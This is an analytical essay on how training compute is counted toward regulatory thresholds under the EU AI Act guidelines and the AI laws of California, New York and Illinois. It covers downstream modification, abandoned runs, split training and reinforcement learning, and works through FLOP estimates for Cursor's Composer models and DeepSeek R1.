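California's law does not mention merging. A merged model has two original training runs, but the statute refers to one. California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural, and the developer used both runs to train the merged parameters, so a court would probably add the compute from both. A developer could argue that it trained two models and then averaged them, and that averaging is not training. That reading would let anyone escape the law by averaging models, and courts tend to avoid such readings when the words allow another.

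### Building on another firm's model in the EU

The lifecycle rule covers only the provider and those working for it. The Commission applies another test when an independent firm, known as a downstream modifier, alters the model. The modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such an effect. Orrick stresses that this one-third test never applies to the original provider. That provider could double its model's compute and still have the same model, while an outside firm that added 34 per cent would become the provider of a new one.

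The example model's pre-training can serve as a base for two illustrations. It took 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line falls at 2.0 × 10^25. A firm that trains all 400 billion active parameters on another trillion tokens stays well below it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the original

A firm that trains them on another 10 trillion tokens exceeds it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the original

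Both firms train as many parameters as the original developer did, so their share of the compute equals their share of the tokens. The Commission uses a relative test because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the altered model's risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such an extensive change will affect those risks.

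Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback. If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The fallback is much stricter when the base model is far above its threshold. A firm that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example base has used 8 per cent of the original compute and is not a provider. If it could not find out or estimate the original compute, the same work would make it a provider. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure or estimate it from the published size of the model and its data.

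Modifying a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP can also push its total compute over that threshold. Suppose a firm takes a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 4 × 10^24. The firm becomes a provider because it has used half the original compute, and under the rule on reused weights, the base model's compute counts toward the new model's total. That total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption of systemic risk applies, although neither firm used that much alone.

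With slightly different numbers, neither company has to notify the Commission. If the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the outside firm adds 2 × 10^24, the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the outside firm added only 22 per cent of the original compute, less than the one-third in the Commission's indicative test, so under that test it is not a provider. The original provider's own model remains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, though it would have crossed the threshold if the original provider had done the extra training itself. The Commission can still designate the modified model as having systemic risk, and it can look beyond the one-third figure if the change is clearly significant.

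The same problem grows when several firms modify a model in turn. If three unconnected firms each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive, the last version has about 2.2 times the compute of the first, yet each firm has added less than a third to the model it received. The guidelines do not explain whether "the original model" means the first in the chain or the one the latest firm received. The Commission thinks few modifications currently exceed a third and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

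### Building on another firm's model in the American states

Under California's SB 53, a base model's compute clearly counts toward the total for an altered version, because the total includes the original training run and the law sets no condition on who carried it out. It is less clear whether that compute also counts when deciding if the firm that altered the model has duties under the law. Suppose one company publishes a base model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and another adds 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. The second company has duties only if it is a frontier developer, which requires that it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications for a frontier model.

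A regulator could argue that those specifications include the counting rule as well as the number. Because the counting rule includes the original run, the company would have "used" the base's compute by building on it. This reading would avoid the odd result of a frontier model with no frontier developer. But it would also make the condition about the person's own use redundant. Anyone who trains a frontier model has, by definition, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in its history, so the condition would always be met if the whole history counted as the person's own use. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a condition without effect. The better view is that the base's compute counts when classifying the company's model but not when deciding whether the company is a frontier developer. New York's text leads to the same answer. Illinois omitted the condition about the person's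 own use, so a regulator there has a stronger case for including the base's compute.

The question matters less as the second company does more of the training. If it contributes three-quarters of the total, its own share passes 10^26 once the model's total reaches 1.33 × 10^26, so the dispute affects only models between 10^26 and 1.33 × 10^26. If it contributes 1 per cent, the dispute affects models between 10^26 and 10^28. The condition mostly protects firms that make light changes to very large models, which was probably its purpose.

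The vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for modifying a model that was already covered. For a base model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that is close to the EU's threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute, but the gap widens for larger models. If the base model took 10^27 operations, a modifier would need more than 3.3 × 10^26 to become a provider in the EU, while SB 1047 would still have applied from 3 × 10^25.

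The table compares how two modifiers are treated. It assumes that reinforcement learning would have counted as fine-tuning under SB 1047, and that neither modifier is connected to the maker of the base model.

| Does the modifier take on duties for the new model? | Base of 4 × 10^25, modifier adds 7 × 10^25 | Base of 1.5 × 10^26, modifier adds 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Yes, at 175 per cent of the original | No, at 27 per cent of the original |
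| California and New York | Probably not, since it used less than 10^26 itself | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Illinois | Arguable | Arguable |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Probably not, since the base was not covered | Yes, above 3 × 10^25 |

SB 1047 would have placed duties on a company that adjusted an already powerful model, but not on one that turned a smaller base model into a frontier model. SB 53 counts all the compute behind a frontier model built from a smaller base, but may leave no one responsible for that model.

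### Cursor's Composer models

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, built on another company's model. Cursor's researchers compared several open models and chose Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. They continued its pre-training on mostly code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

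Cursor did not mention the base model when it announced Composer 2, but users worked it out. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as replying that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. For the next version, released in May 2026, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That figure combines continued pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much compute went to reinforcement learning alone.

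Both versions far exceed the one-third threshold. Cursor used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and more than five times for Composer 2.5. Test results give some support to the Commission's assumption that this much training changes a model significantly, with the larger gain on the kind of work Cursor had specialised the model for. On tasks drawn from Cursor's own engineering work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 by Moonshot's own measurement and Composer 2 scored 73.7.

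Cursor has stated these shares publicly, but its technical report gives no total in FLOP, so any total is a rough estimate. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the earlier model from which Moonshot developed K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, this comes to:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot's further training for K2.5 has to be added. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, another secondary source, reports that K2 and K2.5 each account for half of the base's 15 per cent share of Composer 2.5. If so, the base took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2 would then total about 2.4 × 10^25, with 1.8 × 10^25 from Cursor, and Composer 2.5 about 4 × 10^25, with 3.4 × 10^25 from Cursor. These figures also assume that Cursor measured its shares in operations. If it measured chip-hours or money, its share of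 the operations was probably smaller, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does.

On these estimates, both versions are above the EU's threshold and well below the American states'. They would count as general-purpose models in the EU only if they can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats code as a form of text, but it excludes models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Cursor could argue that Composer is specialised in programming. The Commission could reply that Composer is built on Kimi K2.5 and can plan, search the web and answer questions, so it has kept much of the base model's generality. California's definition of a foundation model similarly requires it to be "designed for generality of output", but this would matter only for a larger Composer.

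The two versions also show why the starting checkpoint matters. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the company built the new version on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. It describes no reuse of Composer 2's parameters, so Composer 2.5's total should exclude the compute Cursor used to train Composer 2, just as version 3's total excluded the compute for versions 1 and 2 in the earlier example.

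To make Composer 2 write faster, Cursor trained extra layers that predict several tokens at once. It started them from scratch on top of a checkpoint taken midway through continued pre-training, taught them to match the main model's predictions, and then trained them together with the rest of the model. Those layers went into the released model, so their training belongs in the EU total even though it began separately from the main training run.

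### Abandoned runs and experiments

Developers also spend heavily on training runs that produce no part of the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this spending for Epoch AI by comparing three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final runs for their released models, including post-training.

Denain and Wu took the spending figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published for their Hong Kong stock-market listings. They matched each year of spending to the models released in the 12-month period starting one quarter later, because companies pay for training some months before release. They then estimated the FLOP for each model and converted it into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a range of utilisation rates. The OpenAI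 estimate came from earlier work by Epoch AI.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. The figures are also shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations could be higher. They also assume inconsistent utilisation rates for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. It still seems safe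 to conclude that final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies. If the same proportions held for operations, a rule that counted all research, as some people propose, would multiply the totals by about four to ten.

The Commission leaves out most of this work. Its guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods. In a clear example, Cursor's researchers experimented on a much smaller model before training Composer 2. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had lower error before reinforcement learning did better after it. The researchers learnt that continued pre-training was worthwhile, but no parameter of the small model went into Composer 2.

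There are good reasons to exclude experiments. One experiment may inform five later models, with no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Denain and Wu also point out that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments by learning which methods work from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models. If experiments counted, two identical models could have very different totals because one developer had relied on published research instead of making the discoveries itself.

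The exclusion is harder to defend when a developer trains several candidates and releases the best. A developer might run ten branches of pre-training with different settings, at 1 × 10^25 FLOP each, and keep the one with the highest test scores. The other nine would contribute no parameters to the released model, but the developer needed them to know which branch to keep. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, where it counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. Applying it to whole runs would give a total of 1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1 × 10^25.

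A provider could argue that the exclusion covers branch comparisons because engineers use them to learn what works. This argument is convincing when people study the results and choose a branch, but less so when a program starts, scores and stops the branches automatically. The losing branches then improve the model through the program's selection rather than through anything people learn from them, so the exclusion's wording would not cover them. The guidelines do not mention automated searches, and a provider that uses one should at least record the search's compute separately.

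Under the EU guidelines, the example model's abandoned branch of 1 × 10^25 FLOP most likely doesn't count toward the total. It would count if the developer had later used a checkpoint from the branch or averaged its parameters into the final model, because the rule on reused weights would then apply. The model is above the EU's threshold either way.

In the American states, the branch counts only if it was part of "the original training run". In everyday speech, a run might include its false starts, and a company's own records of the project would probably include their cost. This broader reading is strongest for a short restart, such as the 2 trillion lost tokens described earlier, because the engineers carried on with the same run. It is weaker for a whole branch, because the statutes measure the computing power a model "was trained using", and the developer threw away the parameters trained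 in the branch. The narrower reading therefore seems better, though no court has considered it.

Counting the branch would raise the example model's total from 6.0 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25, still 3.0 × 10^25 short of the states' threshold. The branch would change the outcome only if the remaining lines brought the total without it above 9.0 × 10^25 but not above 10^26.

### Splitting the work to stay below a threshold

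A developer that expects to pass a compute threshold has a reason to divide the training so that no single total exceeds it. Dividing it into stages does not help, because the states' definition adds the compute for "any subsequent" modifications to that of the original run, and the EU counts compute cumulatively across a model's lifecycle.

Hiring another company to do part of the computation should not exclude it from the developer's total either. For Composer 2, Cursor hired Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, to generate the rollouts for reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Moonshot confirming that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under a commercial agreement. Cursor designed the reinforcement learning and updated the parameters, so it was the developer that modified the model, regardless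 of who owned the chips. In the EU, Fireworks' work would count as done on Cursor's behalf. When it is unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's service, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

Training split between separate legal entities is harder to deal with. Suppose one subsidiary of a group pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25 of further training. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model in all three states. But California also considers how much computing power the developer itself used, and neither subsidiary used more than 10^26 operations. California's law combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates but has no such wording for computing power, and a court might infer that the legislature left it out deliberately. A regulator's best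 argument is that a parent company that planned and paid for both runs initiated the training and used both subsidiaries' computing power. The statute's wording allows this argument but does not explicitly support it.

New York and Illinois have stronger wording, which refers to persons "acting in concert". Two subsidiaries following one plan easily fit that description, and two independent companies might as well. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 together in a partnership that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX has since completed the purchase, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. In New York or Illinois, a regulator could add the two companies' compute for such a joint model whether they were partners or under common ownership.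 In California, the purchase would combine their revenue but not, by itself, their compute.

In the EU, training belongs to the provider's model if it is done "on behalf of the provider". The outside firm in the earlier example had no duties after adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 9 × 10^24. If it did so under an arrangement with the base's provider, its work belongs to the provider's own model, which then exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. A company that has others develop a model and sells it under its own name is also the provider. For a consortium, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider. These rules cover most deliberate splits, but the Commission would have to show that the firms were working together.

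Neither system's wording calls for adding together the training compute of models that stay separate. A company could train two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and have a program send every question to the one better suited to it. Training the models in this product would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither model would pass the states' threshold, which applies to each model and not to the product.

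## Counting reinforcement learning and other post-training

When a developer applies reinforcement learning to its own model, California and the European Union both attribute the compute to that model. But only the update in each training step changes the parameters. Generating and scoring the rollouts also takes compute, and in some training runs it accounts for most of the operations.

### One step of reinforcement learning

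Suppose the developer gives the model a mathematics problem and has it write 16 rollouts. A program scores each answer 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which AgentWiki's *DeepSeek R1* identifies as the method behind R1, the software compares each rollout's score with that average. The right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. After adjusting for how widely the scores vary, the software changes the parameters to make the right rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

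The model therefore learns from its failures as well as its successes. But if all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every rollout's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the group. A developer can discard such a group before the update, but generating it has already used compute.

At 2 FLOP per active parameter to write a token and 6 to learn from it, the example model's 10 trillion rollout tokens, all used for updates, require:

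Rollouts: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Updates: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Together they come to 3.2 × 10^25, just over half as much as pre-training. They raise the model's total from 6.0 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25, which is 0.8 × 10^25 short of the American states' threshold. Counting the abandoned branch of 1.0 × 10^25 would bring the total to 10.2 × 10^25, so the model stays below the threshold only if "the original training run" excludes that branch.

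Generating rollouts accounts for a quarter of the operations when the developer trains on all of them. The share rises to half when the developer keeps one rollout in three, and to nearly two-thirds when it keeps one in five. Discarding rollouts lowers the total if the developer trains on fewer tokens as a result, but raises it if the developer generates more rollouts to replace those discarded.

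| Tokens written | Tokens used for updates | Rollouts (FLOP) | Updates (FLOP) | Total with pre-training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 10 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^25 | 0.48 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | 10 trillion | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.24 × 10^26 |

If the developer needs 10 trillion tokens for updates and keeps less than half of the tokens the model generates, the total passes 10^26 operations. Two developers could train identical models with identical updates and end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one chose problems that were too easy or too hard and had to discard more of the output.

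Rollouts also take up a larger share of chip time than of operations. A model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. If the example model's rollouts ran at 10 per cent of an H100's peak and its updates at 40 per cent, the rollouts would need about 22 million chip-hours and the updates about 17 million. At $2 an hour, the whole stage would cost about $78 million, more than half of it for rollouts. A developer who converted those chip-hours into operations at the pre-training utilisation rate would greatly overstate the total.

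### Rollouts and updates under the two systems

The compute used to update a model's parameters counts under any reading of either law. In California, the compute used to generate rollouts, the model's own attempts at tasks, should count too. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), includes "computing for" any subsequent reinforcement learning, which is broader than computing that changes parameters. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so a developer can hardly argue that generating them was computing for something else. The same reasoning covers rollouts that the developer discarded, since the model generated them for the same training.

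The European Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which includes rollouts. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data that is later discarded, which supports counting discarded rollouts. Its guidelines exclude failed experiments in generating synthetic data, but a rejected rollout is a normal part of a successful run, not a failed experiment.

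The guidelines also use a narrower measure for models without systemic risk, which counts only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This measure applies to the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, and to the one-third test when a firm modifies a model without systemic risk. Such a firm could argue that rollouts contribute only indirectly, because scoring comes between the rollout and the update. Leaving out rollouts would reduce the example model's counted compute for reinforcement learning by a quarter.

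Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase in their study for the Commission's research centre and interpret it broadly. They would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the model generates them with its latest parameters and is trained on them soon afterwards. The Commission would probably accept this interpretation, since it drew on advice from the centre's experts when it wrote the guidelines.

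Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure explored how the game might continue after each one. The search produced better suggestions than the network had made alone, and the network then trained on them. They estimate that producing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. A rule that counted only updates to the network would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. A language model would have to write about 1,600 tokens for every token it learnt from to reach the same ratio.

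Erben and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo Zero's search should count as training compute because the moves were tailored to the program's current level of play and would have been much less useful for training a different model. This argument applies less well to language models, whose rollouts are ordinary text that another model can learn from. But their test depends only on how the developer produced the inputs, so rollouts are not excluded just because another model could reuse them. AlphaGo Zero would fall outside both laws because it can only play Go.

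### Reward models and value functions

Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no compute, but a program cannot easily check whether an essay is helpful. For such tasks developers use a reward model, usually a language model trained on people's judgements. According to *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of DeepSeek's technical reports, the company trained one reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to judge safety, using 106,000 labelled prompts.

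Some methods also need a value function, a model that estimates partway through a rollout how well the rollout is likely to score. These estimates help identify which tokens led to a good result. GRPO does not need a value function because it compares each rollout's score with the group's average.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train both kinds of auxiliary model, "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". The two coincide when, for example, a model grades its own rollouts. Taken literally, this wording could exclude the model's own pre-training compute, because pre-training also produced the grader. The Commission can hardly mean this, since any compute that directly contributes to the model's parameter updates has to count. A more sensible reading is that the provider counts the compute used to train the shared network once, and does not add it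 again for the grader.

Epoch AI criticises the omission of reward models from compute counts. The quality of a reward model's feedback determines how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer may generate millions of responses to build one. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The argument for excluding reward models is that nobody knows how much of their compute to attribute to each model they help train. A developer may use one reward model to train several products, and Erben and colleagues note that even with complete records, it would be very hard to say how much an auxiliary model's compute contributed to the main model's capability.

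For some models the exclusion makes almost no difference. If DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had 37 billion active parameters, like R1, and the answers in its training pairs averaged 1,000 tokens, training on them once would have taken about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a hundred-thousandth of the compute for R1's base model. This estimate omits the pre-training of the network that DeepSeek turned into the reward model, but if that network was R1's base model, R1's total already includes its pre-training.

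Training a value function can take much more compute because it continues throughout reinforcement learning. A value function as large as the example model, trained on all 10 trillion rollout tokens, would take another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would probably count this. They include an auxiliary model's training when it and the main model depend on each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. A value function similarly learns from the current model's rollouts and guides that model's next update. The Commission excludes this compute however closely the two models interact.

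The guidelines do not mention the compute for running a reward model to score rollouts. The exclusion covers only training, and the general rule suggests counting the scoring, because the model would learn nothing without scores. In their general guidance, Erben and colleagues would count running a frozen preference model but not training it. In a case study, however, they leave out the compute an external model used to grade a set of answers, because other developers could reuse the grades. The two positions are compatible if the deciding factor is timing, since grades for a fixed set of answers can be reused, whereas scores for fresh rollouts depend on the model's current state.

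The example model's total includes no compute for scoring, which is reasonable if programs checked the answers. If a reward model of the same size had read every rollout token once, it would have added 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and brought the total to exactly 10^26. The model would still fall outside the states' definition, which requires more than 10^26. If the reward model also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, as some do, the extra compute would put the total over the threshold.

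California's statute does not exclude auxiliary models. Scoring rollouts is part of reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, so its compute probably counts. A regulator could argue the same about the compute used to train a value function that the developer trained during the run and used for nothing else. Including that compute would raise the example model's total to 1.16 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. The developer would reply that the statute measures the computing power used to train one model, and that a value function is a separate model. The regulator's argument seems slightly stronger for a value function that exists only for that run, and weaker for a reward model that the developer already had.

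| Part of reinforcement learning | Example model (FLOP) | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts, including discarded ones | 0.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Running a reward model of equal size | 0.8 × 10^25, if used | Not addressed, probably counts | Probably counts |
| Training a value function of equal size | 2.4 × 10^25, if used | Excluded | Arguable |
| Updating the model | 2.4 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |

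The last column applies to New York and Illinois as well.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

Companies publish little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning, and outside estimates can be several times too high. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimated that its reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, and Erben and colleagues used about the same figure for R1. DeepSeek later reported in *DeepSeek R1* that reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours on H800 chips for R1-Zero and another 41,000 for R1.

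These hours are too few for the one-fifth estimate. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the base model, DeepSeek V3, so one-fifth would be 6 × 10^23. The same analysis assumes a version of the H800 with a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit format. Even at that peak, which no training run sustains, 101,000 hours would produce only:

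(1.01 × 10^5) × 3,600 × (1.5 × 10^15) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

At the 5 to 20 per cent utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the figure would be between 3 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 to 4 per cent of pre-training. Chip-hours give a similar result. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about 55 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours, and R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours are 3.7 per cent of that. AgentWiki gives nearly the same percentage. The cost estimate was also too high. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* repeats an estimate of around $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning, but at $2 per chip-hour, the published hours come to $202,000 for R1-Zero and $82,000 for R1.

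The published hours may leave out failed attempts. But unless they also leave out most of the successful run, the one-fifth figure is wrong, and R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics took far less compute than Epoch AI supposed. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability per operation, but it also makes R1-Zero poor evidence that reinforcement learning had already become a large part of total training compute.

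Figures for other early reasoning models are also low. Epoch AI's figure for o1 is an outside estimate that rests partly on a guess about which model OpenAI started from. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports about 140,000 H100 hours for the reasoning phase of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or roughly 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 20 per cent. The figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was below 10^20 FLOP. The Decoder notes that "reasoning training" has no precise definition and may include fine-tuning on worked examples, so these figures do not all measure reinforcement learning.

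Since mid-2025, companies have described a much larger reinforcement learning stage. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, and a chart in its presentation showed the two as about equal. xAI gave no FLOP figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell whether the chart measured operations or chip time. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor reported that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 coding model took more compute than was used to pre-train the base model.

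| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training | Outside estimate |
| R1-Zero | About 1 to 4 per cent of pre-training | Calculated from DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 FLOP for all reasoning training | Outside estimate from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pre-training | xAI's statement, without FLOP figures |
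| Composer 1.5 | More than the base's pre-training | Cursor's statement, without FLOP figures |

Digital Applied goes further, claiming that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training at frontier companies in general. Its examples do not establish this. One of them is R1, which used more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Cursor's case is unusual because the company did not pre-train a model from scratch.

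It is not known whether compute for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every three to five months. The clearest support for that rate was the jump from o1 to its successor o3, which Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used to illustrate possible growth. At that rate, reinforcement learning would soon have reached the limit set by training budgets. If its compute started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute in early 2025, and pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, the two would be equal after about 7 to 14 months, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Grok 4 fits the early end of this range if xAI's claim is accurate.

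In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning and were getting major gains from it. This suggests that reinforcement learning compute kept growing but does not establish how fast. Most likely, the tenfold jumps ended once it rivalled pre-training compute, and it has since grown more nearly in line with companies' budgets.

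### The 2024 case for counting only pre-training

This growth undermines Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal to leave post-training out of the total. They argued that it used little compute, was impractical to measure, and was not covered by the scaling laws. They cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they thought regulators should account for this when setting the threshold and testing models, not by counting the compute.

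Their claim about the size of post-training was accurate when they made it. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest post-training stage they knew of used about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. R1-Zero's corrected figure would also have been consistent with their claim. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 are not, if the companies' statements are right, and neither is the example model, in which reinforcement learning uses 53 per cent as much compute as pre-training. A rule that omits this stage would now leave out a third or more of the operations used to train some models.

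The argument from scaling laws has weakened less. *The promise of reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek found steady gains in reasoning as it used more compute for reinforcement learning, much as in pre-training. But one company's training runs don't establish a law that holds across hundreds of models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and suggests that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. No one can yet predict a model's general ability from its reinforcement learning compute as well as scaling laws predict loss from pre-training compute.

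That objection doesn't justify leaving reinforcement learning out, though it is a good argument against treating all operations as equal. Omitting reinforcement learning gives its operations a weight of zero, although the evidence from o1 and R1-Zero suggests that they added more capability per operation than further pre-training would have. An unweighted sum probably still gives them too little weight, but it is more accurate than omitting them.

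Legislators have addressed much of Heim and Koessler's practical objection that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would burden many more firms. The EU's one-third test exempts most downstream firms, and California's definition of a frontier developer exempts most firms that use little compute of their own. California also requires a new transparency report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers must still keep a running total of compute, but they don't have to publish a report after every small update.

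Reinforcement learning makes planning harder. Before pre-training, the developer decides how many tokens the model will process. In reinforcement learning, the number also depends on the model's behaviour, because rollouts can grow longer as the model learns to reason. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. If the example model's rollouts were 25 per cent longer than planned, its reinforcement learning would take 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing its total to exactly 10^26. This matters in California because the Department of Technology's review of the definitions must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

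Heim later co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, including post-training, though it notes that its co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. Erben and colleagues add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared. Two of the three reasons from 2024 were easy to accept because of the third, that post-training used little compute. This is no longer true of every model.

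### Preference training, safety training and evaluations

Some post-training still uses very little compute. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its post-training was direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers without a separate reward model or repeated rollouts. The institute collected prompts and had its own model and several others answer them. Another model, such as GPT-4o, graded the answers, and the institute paired useful answers with less useful ones.

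A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, then calculated how likely it was to write each answer. During training, the software made the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference model. Training took 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running the reference model took 2:

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The model's earlier training took about 4 × 10^25 operations, or 80,000 times as many as its preference training, which raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues count the reference model's calculations because these are useful only for training that particular model. The researchers exclude the computation used to write and grade the answers, since other developers could reuse the results.

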